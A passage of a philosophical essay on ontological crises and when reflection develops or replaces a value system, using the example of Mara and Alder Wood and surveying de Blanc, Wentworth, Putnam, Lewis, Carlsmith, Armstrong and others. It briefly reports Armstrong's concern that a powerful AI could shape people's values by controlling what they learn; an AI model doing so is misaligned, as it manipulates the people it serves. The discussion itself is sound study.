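De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle of the longer one. The third of its five positions returns to itself with probability 0.28 and to each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36.

De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc, works only for finite models, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different sizes, or agents whose sensors have changed. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader asks why he chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution is treated as the approximation. Another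 thinks it is too early to look for an algorithm, because choosing an ontology raises so many unsolved philosophical problems. De Blanc might partly agree, since he hoped others would find better solutions.

De Blanc also considers avoiding the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its ontology changes. Mara's goal might then be to see and hear an ancient wood. But a good enough recording would satisfy that goal, and she wants the wood itself. De Blanc rejects this approach for a similar reason. People who build agents care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

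### Agents that never change their ontology

An ideal agent may not be able to have an ontological crisis. Decision theorists usually give an agent a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis the agent can consider. Learning shifts probability between these hypotheses but never adds a new one. If the prior is rich enough, the agent can model whatever it observes in its original terms; otherwise, it becomes more and more confused. In both cases, its utility function applies as before.

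If Mara were such an agent, she would describe Alder Wood as many trees that share their genes and happen to be joined at the root. "Felled" would still mean that someone had cut down the trees, so the record of 1740 would show her belief was false.

This is a fair objection to the claim that every agent will face such crises. But an agent that never has one may still end up with the wrong goal. If designers wrote its utility function, the old terms may no longer refer to what they had in mind. And a Mara with a fixed ontology would go on caring about trunks only because she had learned about trees before roots, which doesn't show that the trunks were what mattered to her.

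People seem to do something in between. Dai suggests that we keep our everyday ontology and our values, and add rules for consulting physics in particular situations. We then don't have to decide, for example, which movements of particles amount to pain. Mara could likewise keep thinking about trees and ask the biologist for advice when one falls ill. Dai doubts that this approach would be enough in a future where people might have very many copies of themselves. For Mara, it would fail much sooner, when somebody offered to move the root.

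### Rescuing a value

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article in an online encyclopedia, recommends that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way. The article imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They can conclude that the moving particles are the heat they wanted all along. If they instead despair because the universe contains no real heat, they are assuming that heat must be fundamental to be worth having, which is a value judgment that physics doesn't support.

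Arbital suggests finding a good translation by asking what we would have valued if we had always known the facts and nobody had told us to be upset about them. If Mara had always known that Alder Wood was one plant, she might have loved the root and taken "never felled" to mean that nobody had ever dug it up. Or she might have thought of the trunks as we think of blades of grass, and never cared whether anyone cut them. But a Mara who had always known this would have had a different education, and her answer might reflect that education instead of the values the actual Mara has now.

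The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on this subject for usually choosing examples in which the right resolution seems fairly obvious. Heat is one such example, because physics offers a single good candidate for what heat is. Arbital's article also considers a harder case, in which people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. After discovering that the two are different, they could go on valuing both or come to feel differently about one. The article doesn't say which they should do.

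Consistency does not settle such questions. As Arbital points out, someone who feels nothing about warmth can be consistent, and so can someone who values the motion of particles, and neither wants to become like the other. The article appeals instead to the intuition of a person who is still confused, who will probably not think it sensible to end up valuing nothing. That is a good reason for Mara not to give up on the wood altogether, but it doesn't help her choose between the root and the trunks.

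Arbital distinguishes feelings from theories built on false beliefs. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had decided that caloric was what made warmth good should go back to her liking for warmth and start again from there, rather than look for the most similar fluid. Similarly, someone who thought goodness was whatever God wanted could, after losing her faith, mourn the loss forever, obey whatever most resembles God, or return to the moral feelings that had made the theory attractive. All three are consistent, but according to the article, most people would probably prefer the last.

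This approach treats the feelings as closer to essential than the theory, which won't suit everyone. As Arbital notes, the conviction that everyone has rights may have developed partly from the belief that God created all souls equal. Someone who went back to the feelings she had before any theology might lose that conviction, even if it was the one she was proudest of. And the nun's devotion was not a theory about some earlier feeling. If she loved God, neither a substitute nor a return to her childhood sense of right and wrong would preserve what she valued.

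### Values about things nobody observes

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes the difficulty in terms of latent variables, which an agent infers but does not observe. For example, a person sees patterns of light and infers that there are trees. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about such variables.

People's values seem to concern the actual state of the world, described in their own terms. People want others to be happy and not merely to look happy, so they don't just value their own estimates of how things are. They also had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so they don't value complete physical states of the world. But their description may not fit anything in the world, as when somebody wants ghosts to be happy. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model, and what makes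 them correspond.

Anyone who tries to help the agent has the same problem. A forester who used Mara's old model might fence the oldest trunks and let a pipeline cut through the root. If he used his own model, it wouldn't contain the separate trees she had asked him to protect. Asking her to rank pictures of possible futures wouldn't help much, because a wood with a dying root can look healthy for years. In Wentworth's example, someone might rank two worlds equally because the pictures of one don't show a genocide happening there. An AI system could conclude from such answers that people object to genocide only when it is reported.

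He thinks that some latent variables do correspond to something in the world. For example, the concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you about others. Even an alien with very different concepts could notice this pattern.

### Variables that survive translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make part of this idea precise in *Natural Latents*. They ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains the information needed to work out the value of one of the first agent's latent variables. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on how to divide some evidence into parts and make the same predictions about it.

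Suppose the evidence consists of two samples of leaves, one from the north end of Alder Wood and one from the south. Each sample reveals the plant's genetic type and the amount of insect damage at that end, and the damage at one end is unrelated to the damage at the other. Alice uses the genetic type as her latent variable. It meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the genetic type, neither sample tells us anything more about the other.
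- **Redundancy:** either sample is enough to reveal the genetic type.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Bob's variable only has to meet the first, so he could use the genetic type together with the insect damage in the north. Alice's variable can still be worked out from his, since his includes the genetic type. The first theorem shows that this is true of any variable Bob could use. A variable that accounts for the whole connection between the two samples must contain everything they have in common, including the genetic type.

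The second theorem shows that only natural latents have this guarantee. If Alice had used the genetic type together with the damage in the north, Bob could have used the whole southern sample as his variable. That variable also meets the mediation condition, because once we know the southern sample, the northern one adds no information about it. But the southern sample doesn't reveal the damage in the north, so Alice's variable can't be worked out from it.

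These results also hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The result is usually the same for both batches. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the result of the first is only 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the first batch's result to within about 0.12 bits.

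But natural latents don't always exist, and the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions leaves out much of what happens in an ontological crisis. Agents often change their ontology because the old one made bad predictions. Mara's old picture implied that poisoning one trunk would not harm its neighbours, and the new one implies that it might. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that an old concept is safe where the old theory predicted correctly and the new theory explains the same connections.

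Many things people value do not meet the redundancy condition either. If the men of 1740 had cut only the northern trunks, leaves from the south might show no trace of it, and somebody who knew only about those leaves couldn't work out whether any of the wood had ever been felled. A particular new ontology may still have room for B, but nothing guarantees that it will. The genetic type is guaranteed to translate, but that doesn't show it is what Mara cares about. A cutting in the next county would have the same genetic type, so we can't use the type to determine whether she wants the plant or the place.

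### Gold and jade

Philosophers of language have asked a related question about words for natural kinds, such as gold, water and tigers. According to *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* (Hacking, 2007), both Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam denied that a list of familiar features gives such a word its meaning. *Is Semantics Possible?* (Putnam, 1970) points out that gaseous gold is still gold, although it is neither hard nor yellow. Kripke held that if the animals we call cats turned out to be demons, we would have discovered that they weren't cats.

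If an agent that wants gold wants the chemical element, then gold's hidden structure is essential to the value. A cloud of gold vapour would count as gold, and a perfect imitation wouldn't. If the agent instead wants something yellow that lasts, it would accept the imitation but not the vapour. Both wants may lead to the same purchases until somebody can make good imitations.

The difference may even lie outside the person who has the want. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, argued that two people in the same psychological state can mean different things by the same word. He imagined a distant planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. If he is right, and if people want whatever their words refer to, someone on Earth and her double on the other planet want different liquids when they want what they call "water".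 The liquid's chemical composition would then be essential to their values, even if neither of them knows any chemistry. But people don't have to want whatever their words refer to, since someone can use the word "gold" correctly and care only about the colour.

Kripke and Putnam also disagreed about what makes something the same kind of stuff, although many philosophers speak of a single "Kripke–Putnam" theory. Hacking sums up the difference as "essence for Kripke, and interest for Putnam". For Putnam, water is any liquid with the same important physical properties as the water around here, and which properties are important depends on our interests. Ordinary iron is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of an element with different atomic weights. Putnam says that whether a sample of just one isotope is the same substance as ordinary iron may also depend on our interests.

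The word "jade" covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, with unrelated compositions. If lovers of jade had always wanted a single hidden structure, learning this would show them that they had been valuing two different things under one name, like the people who valued both chili peppers and fireplaces for their "heat". If they wanted a beautiful stone to carve, they could go on valuing both minerals as before.

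The blog post *contra to putnams twin earth* (2009), which draws on a book by the philosopher Joseph LaPorte, says that Chinese buyers knew early on that jadeite differed from nephrite. They had long prized nephrite above everything else and taken great care to get the genuine stone. When a large shipment of jadeite arrived near the end of the 18th century, they could tell by its feel that it was a different material, and they called it "new jade". Eventually they called both stones jade and used them in much the same way. Jadeite is now more valuable than nephrite.

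So composition seems not to have been essential to what these buyers wanted. But they may have wanted only nephrite at first, and then acquired a taste for a second stone. To tell which happened, we would have to know why they accepted it. If they thought the new stone had everything they had loved in the old one, their values probably stayed the same.

### When the agent has never considered the question

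If we ask Mara whether she means the root or the trunks, and she has never thought about it, her answer might depend on whether the biologist first shows her a photograph of the root or takes her for a walk among the trunks. The conversation would then have at least partly shaped her answer.

Experts can't decide for Mara either. Putnam held that ordinary speakers rely on experts to settle what a word such as "gold" applies to. A botanist can likewise tell her what counts as one plant, but not whether one plant is what she wants to keep.

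Putnam's appeal to interests is more promising, although it seems circular here, because the agent's interests are part of the value system we are trying to describe. Her other values can still help to settle what this one is about. If she has always loved the wood for its age, she has a reason to care more about the ancient root than the younger trunks, but if she has spent years drawing particular trees, she has a reason to care about the trunks.

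Mara might also have had a definite preference before she had the concepts to state it. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) describes a buyer who has heard of quantum computers but not of the property that defines them. The buyer may suspect that there are two kinds and want only one of them, but she can't write a contract that says which. If she learns that a certain company makes the kind she doesn't want, she can ask for the right to return the computer if that company made it. Similarly, Mara could have told the fund years ago to protect whatever had been growing there since before the village existed. That instruction would have picked out the root, although she had never heard of it. If she would have agreed to the instruction then, that is some evidence that the root was what she cared about.

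Sometimes there may be no such evidence to find, even when a goal seems clear. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* discusses a machine that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that we might have to say what a carbon atom is, and what its protons are made of, without knowing what physicists will discover next. In an online exchange about *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant argues that without a true boundary between diamond and everything else, there would be no fact about what the machine should count as diamond. Another replies that assuming such a boundary means assuming that our intuitions already settle every case, and that even a true boundary could have gaps. For instance, we can leave open whether a diamond is still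 the same diamond after someone takes it apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together.

Mara's values may have a similar gap. Perhaps nothing about her settled whether she wanted to keep the root, the trunks or the place. If the developer offers to move the root to the next county, she will have to decide, and either answer may be compatible with everything she valued before. But if he proposes to destroy the root and put a car park on the site, she doesn't need to know which one she wanted to keep, because she would lose all three.

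## When does reflection develop a value system, and when does it replace it?

To choose between the root, the trunks and the place, Mara would probably find out what she could, try to picture each outcome, and think it over. Many philosophers hold that she really values whatever she would care about if she did all this perfectly. We can call an imagined improvement of this kind, such as full information or a more vivid imagination, an idealization.

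This suggests a test. An agent's essential values are the ones that would survive ideal reflection. A change develops her value system if ideal reflection would have led her to it, and any other change replaces at least part of the system.

Sen's test changes only a person's factual beliefs, but reflection can change a person's values without new facts. Suppose Mara would be appalled if anyone burned logs from Alder Wood, yet she heats her house with logs from woods just as old. She knows where the logs come from. If she compared the two cases, she might change her fuel, or she might decide that she had been sentimental about Alder Wood. Sen's test does not apply to either change. The new test counts a change as a development if she would make it after reflecting well.

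### Wanting to want something

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) gives one of the best-known versions of the idea. He defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

In his view, to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful drug addict may crave his high while hating the craving and wishing that he wanted to be sober. He therefore values being sober, even though he desires the high. The definition also covers people who have temporarily lost the desire for what they value. In the symposium where the paper first appeared, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that someone who is ill, exhausted or in despair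 can see how much good there is to achieve and still have no desire to achieve it. If a hard winter left Mara like this, but she wished she could care about the wood again, she would still value it in this sense.

He takes conditions to be ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Mara would have to imagine, as vividly as anyone can, what it would be like if the wood stood for another three centuries, and if families lived there instead. If she would then want to want the wood kept, keeping it is a value for her.

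The developer might imagine all this just as well and still want to want the houses, so it matters who "we" are. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, reports that Lewis called his own position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", and explains that on such a view what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes. We are asking about one agent's value system, so we can apply the definition to one person at a time.

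It isn't obvious why a desire about one's desires should override them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Harriet, who sadistically wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most of us side with her wish to be rid of the sadism, but as Carlsmith points out, both are only desires. In other cases we might side with the desire she wishes she didn't have. Suppose Mara's friends tell her it is self-indulgent to love trees while people are poor. She still loves the wood but wishes she could stop. By this definition she doesn't value the wood, although someone who knew her well might think that the love went much deeper than the shame. A defender of the definition could predict that the shame would disappear if she imagined everything vividly enough, but the love might disappear instead.

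### Ideal advisors

Other accounts rely more on information than on imagination. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples of how information seems to improve our desires. You would no longer want to drink what is in a glass if you learned that it was poison, or to see a man hanged if you learned that he was the defence attorney and not the accused. A philosopher would be less keen to become a lifeguard after learning that lifeguards earn less than philosophers.

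As in the owl's departure, each person in these examples was wrong about what would satisfy a want they already had. Carlsmith suspects that idealization is appealing partly because of cases like these, where it only has to correct mistakes about means. It is much harder to work out which wants a person should keep when those wants conflict.

On the simplest full-information account, what is good for you is whatever you would want for yourself if you knew everything relevant. But a fully informed Mara would not want to read a survey of the county's owls, because she would already know what was in it, while the actual Mara has good reason to read it. In the 1980s, Peter Railton proposed avoiding this problem by asking what the informed self would want the *actual* self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated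 and that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Philosophers call the informed self in such accounts an ideal advisor.

These are accounts of what is good for a person, so we have to adapt them before using them to decide what is essential to a value system. The natural way is to call Mara's concern for Alder Wood essential if her advisor would want her to keep it. In Lonnie's case, the advisor and the traveller both want the traveller to feel better. The account becomes more controversial when an advisor would recommend an aim different from the person's own.

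### Why should Mara listen to her advisor?

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) doubts that the advisor's standpoint has any authority over the original person. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati starts from the idea that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. To understand every way a person's life could go, the advisor may need feelings that the person lacks. Norlin gives the example of a person who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her advisor can fully understand how uncomfortable this makes them only by empathising with them, but if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what the empathetic advisor wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would.

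Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, discusses Rosati's related complaint that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivational system, even though her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with it. Beaulieu replies by treating these ideals as part of the person's motivation too. This works well if the tactless person wishes she were kinder, since she then already wants her advisor's empathy for herself, but it doesn't help if she has no such wish.

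Rosati also argues that an ideal advisor may be impossible. She is interested in choices that would change what you love and hate, such as whether to live a religious or a secular life, rather than choices like liquorice or peach ice cream, which leave your tastes the same. The sort of person who can appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others is normally very different from the sort who can appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

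In another objection, quoted by Murphy (1999), the philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that our capacity to value things as we do is partly shaped by the limitations that full information would remove. This may well be true of C, Mara's wish to keep this wood and not just one like it. She knows Alder Wood well and has only read about most other woods. An advisor who knew every wood on Earth equally well might not have a favourite. If so, C would not survive ideal reflection, even though Mara made no mistake in coming to love the wood she knew.

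Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. He regards it as an empirical question whether people would care what their advisors wanted. He adds that her arguments don't apply to accounts that limit the advisor's information to what the person herself could know. Rosati's own "ordinary optimal conditions" are similarly modest, since they require only that someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

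For our purposes the limited version is better, because it keeps the advisor recognisably close to Mara and leaves room for C. However, it makes the verdict depend on a person's abilities. Mara might be able to learn to imagine how homeless families live, while her neighbour Tomas, who cares only about the price of his house, might not. Coming to care about those families might then develop her value system but replace his.

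### Choosing an idealization

Carlsmith raises the more general problem that we have to choose an idealization before we can use it, and different choices give different results. He imagines a version of himself who has gained full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons no human could follow, and insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. We could say that it sees something precious that Carlsmith can't, or that it has become an alien.

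If Carlsmith's real values are defined as whatever the idealization produces, asking whether the being has kept them can't tell us whether the idealization was the right one. So we need another way to decide which process is right. Carlsmith considers specifying it without reference to the person's attitudes, according to her actual attitudes, or according to the attitudes she would have after idealization.

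Full information looks like the best candidate for a process that doesn't refer to a person's attitudes, because someone who knows everything has no more facts to learn. But she may still be torn between two things she wants for their own sake, and if facts didn't settle such conflicts before, more facts may not settle them now. We could also require her to be calm, empathetic or consistent, but then we would have to explain why she should decide when calm rather than emotional, and our answer would probably reflect what we value.

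There are problems with using Mara's actual attitudes to determine which kinds of reflection develop her values. She may have no settled view about how to reflect, or she may have a bad one, such as a policy of never reading anything by people who build houses. And if a method she trusts implies that she should give up the wood, she can reasonably take this as evidence against the method. She couldn't do so if her present views about reflection settled everything.

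If we appeal instead to the method Mara would choose after idealization, we have to say which idealization we mean, which is the question we were trying to answer. We could accept any method that people would approve of after going through it, but that condition is too easy to satisfy. If somebody brainwashed Mara into wanting only paperclips, she might well be grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, even though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book and insight afterwards. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the same technique could have persuaded her of anything at all. A speaker who could have convinced the same audience of the opposite view is a dubious source of values. But as Carlsmith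 observes, people would also have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there. By this standard, fact D, Mara's childhood beside Alder Wood, would make her love of the wood suspect, since she might have loved whichever wood she grew up beside.

In practice, we choose an idealization partly by what we already value. C will probably count as essential if we think good reflection respects people's attachments, and as incidental if we think it should make people more impartial. The result of the test may therefore depend on little more than our existing opinion of loving one particular wood.

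### When the order of considerations matters

Stuart Armstrong gives another reason to doubt that there is one set of values for reflection to find. In a 1950 survey, interviewers asked Americans whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, and 36% said yes. They then asked whether American journalists should be able to report freely from the Soviet Union, and 66% said yes. When they reversed the order, 90% said yes about the American journalists and 73% about the communist ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37% of people would have answered the question about communist journalists differently in the other order.

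Armstrong concludes that many of these people's values were underdetermined. They cared about both press freedom and their country, and the first question brought one concern or the other to mind. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer reflected their real values.

A defender of idealization can reply that these people were answering off the cuff, and that someone who had thought about both questions for a week might have given the same answers in either order. But careful reflection can also depend on order. Suppose Mara gives Alder Wood and housing for local families a weight of 0.5 each, and plans to read a naturalist's memoir and a report on homelessness. The memoir raises the weight a reader gives the wood by 0.3, but only if that weight is already at least 0.4. The report lowers it by 0.3, but only if it is at most 0.6.

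| What Mara reads first | Weight of the wood after one book | Weight of the wood after both |
|---|---|---|
| The memoir | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The report | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both Maras end up with the same information, but one cares mostly about the wood and the other mostly about housing. Neither would change her priorities by rereading the book that failed to impress her, because it would fail again. Even an ideal reader might let one book affect how she judged another, because she has to judge the second book by some standard, and the first may have taught her to see what was at stake.

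If the order matters, whoever chooses the order can choose the values. Armstrong is concerned about artificial agents, since a powerful system meant to serve people's values could shape those values by controlling what people learn and when. He thinks we need to choose how to fill the gaps in human values, and that no way of doing so is neutral. For example, someone may want to know whether the way he behaves when drunk reveals his true values. Armstrong would ask him whether he wants it to, which he will probably decide when he is sober.

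### Partial convergence

The best reply to both Carlsmith and Armstrong is that reflection doesn't have to lead to a single result. Carlsmith himself suggests this when he points out that hardly any of the people he might plausibly become would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to eating them would be a mistake by his own standards. Similarly, people who can't agree on the best voting system can still agree to reject one that would make everybody lose badly.

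We can build this into the test by considering every reasonable way an agent might reflect. A value is essential if it survives all of them and incidental if it survives none. If it survives only some, the test doesn't classify it. In the example of the two books, each Mara still gives the wood some weight, so her concern for the wood is essential. The test doesn't settle whether the wood matters more to her than housing, because that depends on which book she reads first.

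I think this is the best version of the proposal. We still have to say which ways of reflecting are reasonable, but we can agree to exclude a blow to the head without agreeing on the ideal amount of empathy. However, the more ways of reflecting we allow, the fewer values will survive in all of them, and perhaps none will if we allow the galaxy-sized brain.

One reader of Carlsmith's argument adds that some people have more to lose from reflection than others. Someone with no firm convictions about what matters has little to lose by adopting whatever most forms of reflection would recommend, but someone with convictions she would fight for might lose them through a process she barely understands. She could choose a conservative process that fills in what she is unsure about and leaves her convictions alone. Mara could then reflect on whether she cares more about the root or the trunks without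 risking her love of the wood, though a value that survives only because she protected it from scrutiny has hardly been tested.

Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves are advisors whom we may ignore. A man who learned that ideal reflection would turn him into a villain could still refuse to become one. So when we decide what to value, we are partly creating ourselves and not only discovering what we already valued.

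### Replacement, development and refinement

People's values change in less orderly ways than they would under perfect reflection. Nora Ammann, who argues that human values are malleable, distinguishes several kinds of change. In value replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one about the same matter. Her example is Anna, who eats meat until she changes her mind about the moral standing of animals. In value development, a person gains a value without losing one, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still admiring courage. In value refinement, a person adopts a more detailed version of a value she already had. For example, Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

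These categories are useful, but they overlap, and Ammann doesn't claim otherwise. Anna may always have cared about suffering and only now extended that concern to pigs, so we could call her change a refinement. It also matters how much a new value takes away from the old ones. Suppose Mara, who gives 3,000 to the wood, begins to care about the river meadow as well. If she gives to the meadow out of her holiday money, the wood still gets 3,000. If she divides the 3,000 equally between them, the wood gets 1,500. She still values the wood, but she now trades it off against something she used to give no weight.

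We can test this more exactly by asking whether a change reverses anything the earlier value system had settled. Suppose Mara has settled views on 60 of 100 possible choices and no view on the other 40. If she settles one more each year and never reverses an earlier view, after 40 years she will have filled every gap and will still agree with everything she had settled at the start. But two people who start with the same 60 views could fill all 40 gaps in opposite ways. They would then agree on only 60 choices, though neither had reversed anything. Passing the test therefore shows that a change is compatible with the old system, but not that the old system required it.

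Ammann uses a similar point to distinguish real change from the unfolding of a value that was there all along. In her view, a change is real only if it could have gone differently. She imagines a child who hates all violence and might grow up either to be a pacifist or to support a strong state because it keeps the peace. If one of these values was already latent in the child, we would have no way of telling which, and saying it was there would not help us predict anything.

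She also argues that value change is unavoidable. People have limited minds and start life without a complete picture of the world, so they sometimes meet entirely new situations. If they have no attitude to such a situation, they can form one only by changing their values. This argument goes too far if it is meant to cover every new situation. Someone who wants fewer children to die already has an attitude to a disease she has never heard of, because her want is general enough to cover it. The argument is stronger for cases such as the root and the trunks, where Mara's earlier values may not have supplied an answer.

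Ammann answers the objection that all these changes are superficial because each serves a deeper value that stays fixed. On this view, a man who learns to love poetry may only have found a new way to get pleasure. Ammann replies that we can always invent a deeper value to explain away a change, and that an explanation that fits every possible change is uninformative. Mill's account of the miser has the same problem.

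### Aspiration and transformative experience

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work towards a value they do not yet fully have. Suppose Mara takes a course on mosses. She finds most of them dull, but suspects that something in them is worth loving and hopes to learn to see it. In Callard's words, she has an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Callard calls her reasons proleptic, because they rest on a value she expects to understand better later. If she succeeds, she will have guided herself to the new value.

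This gives us a natural way to describe a change as an agent's own achievement. If a developer's leaflet leaves Mara bored by trees, that change just happens to her, whereas she worked to love mosses. By Lewis's definition, she arguably valued mosses from the start of the course, since she wanted to want to look at them. On Callard's view, she was still learning to value them. Either way, the course connects the old Mara to the new one.

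But a change that someone works to achieve can still replace their values. An ambitious young man might work for years to stop caring about the village he came from. If he succeeds, he will have guided himself to values that are nothing like his old ones. A change can also develop someone's values without their having aspired to it. Mara might come to love mosses because she broke her ankle in the wood and had nothing else to look at for an hour.

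L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deals with changes that people cannot fully guide in this way. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach us things we could not have learned otherwise and change what we care about. If Paul is right, Mara cannot know beforehand what being a parent would be like for her, so she can't have the full imaginative acquaintance that Lewis requires, however hard she thinks.

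This explains how a change came about, but not whether it developed the value system or replaced it. If Mara has a child, she may care more about the child than she has ever cared about anything. She may still want Alder Wood kept, perhaps all the more because she wants her child to climb its trees. In Ammann's terms that is development, even though she couldn't have imagined it. But someone can also replace a value after a change that was easy to imagine. Mara might know exactly what having a bigger garden would be like, and give up the wood to get one.

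A person who aspires to new values helps change her own values, and a transformative experience can change them in ways she could not have assessed beforehand. Neither idea provides a test of whether her old and new values belong to the same system. But they show that imagining the result in advance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to count as development.

### A hundred choices

Most changes in people's values are much smaller than these, but small changes add up. Suppose Mara has now settled 100 choices between pairs of options, and we describe her value system by those choices. Each year she reverses one of them, never the same one twice. We call two value systems the same if they agree on at least 90 of the 100 choices.

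| Years compared | Choices on which they agree | Do they count as the same? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 90 | Yes |
| 10 and 20 | 90 | Yes |
| 0 and 20 | 80 | No |
| 0 and 100 | 0 | No |

Agreement on 90 choices isn't transitive, just as similarity between neighbouring cups of coffee isn't, so it can't make two value systems the same. A stricter threshold has the same problem. If we require agreement on 99 choices, year 0 matches year 1 and year 1 matches year 2, but year 0 doesn't match year 2. Only requiring complete agreement avoids this, but it implies that Mara has a new value system every year.

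One way to avoid this problem is to compare each year directly with the start. Mara then has her original values up to year 10 and loses them in year 11, when only 89 choices agree. Those two years differ by a single choice, but this may be tolerable, since any line through a gradual change separates cases that are nearly the same. A worse problem is that the result depends on which year we start from. If we compare each year with year 5 instead, years 10 and 11 both match, and the first year that doesn't is year 16.

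Sometimes there is a good reason to choose a particular starting point. If Mara left written instructions with the fund in year 0, its trustees might reasonably ask whether she still has the values that led her to write them. But they should not just count how many times she has changed her mind, because that would give a change about which of two gates to paint the same weight as a decision that the wood should become a car park.

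The other way out is to look for an unbroken chain of small steps, each endorsed by Mara. Her value system in year 100 could then continue the one from year 0, even though they disagree about every choice. Being linked by such a chain is transitive, so this avoids the problem. But it matters which Mara does the endorsing. If she only has to approve of each change after making it, gradual brainwashing will pass the test. If she has to approve beforehand, she might still accept every step towards values that would have horrified the Mara of year 0. We could require the approval of every earlier Mara, but then the Mara of year 0 could veto any change she disliked, and a seven-year-old Mara could veto most of her adult life. We would also be comparing each year directly with the start again, using her approval instead of a count.

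A chain of small changes, each endorsed at the time, can also lead in several directions. In one possible life, Mara reverses choices 1 to 50 over fifty years, and in another she reverses choices 51 to 100. Both resulting value systems continue the one she started with, but they disagree with each other about all 100 choices. It would be very strange to say that the two later Maras had the same values. So a chain can show that a value system has continued, but only a direct comparison can show whether it is still of the same type.

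The developer could exploit this. Suppose he sends Mara a carefully chosen leaflet every year, and each one persuades her to reverse one choice. If he would have used the same methods to lead her to whatever values suited him, her endorsements are weak evidence that her new values developed from her old ones. They would be stronger evidence if she could explain each change by something she already cared about, and would still accept that explanation after learning who wrote the leaflets.

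Even if we know how Mara's values changed, we may not know whether to act on the old or the new ones. *Remaining True to Ourselves* considers a similar question about patients who have lost much of their mental ability. It discusses the view that a person's present perspective has special standing for as long as she can still care about things, and that her former values matter only once she no longer can. The paper argues that past values can sometimes bear on a person's present interests, but denies that either the past or the present must have exclusive authority. If Mara tells the trustees in year 20 that she wants her money to go to the library, they might do as she asks and still keep the promise she made in year 0 to the man who mends the fences.

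## Are some values essential to the person who holds them?

When Mara told the trustees to send her money to the library, nobody doubted that she was the woman who had once left them instructions about the wood. But people do say that someone whose values have changed enough is a different person now. This suggests another test, by which a value is essential if its holder could not lose it and still be herself. Philosophers have looked for such values in what people cannot bring themselves to do, and psychologists in what people say about patients, old friends and invented characters who change.

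### What a person cannot bring herself to do

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discusses Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant, and he knew that people had reasons for wanting him to, but he could not bring himself to do it. Frankfurt calls this kind of limit a volitional necessity. A person under such a limit cannot bring herself to act against something she cares about, and she endorses the limit because she does not want to become someone who could.

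In another of his examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds she can't go through with it, though no new argument has occurred to her. She has run into a limit of her will that she didn't know about when she decided.

Frankfurt thinks that such limits define a person's will. In his view, the essence of a particular person is what she must will, just as the essence of a triangle is what it must be. He says that when volitional necessities stop us from betraying what we care about most, they keep us from violating "not our duties or our obligations but ourselves".

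Suppose the developer offers the fund enough money to buy two larger woods if Mara, who sits on its committee, will sign away Alder Wood. She concludes that she should accept, but can't bring herself to sign. If she is glad that she can't, then C, her wish to keep this particular wood, not just one like it, is a volitional necessity for her.

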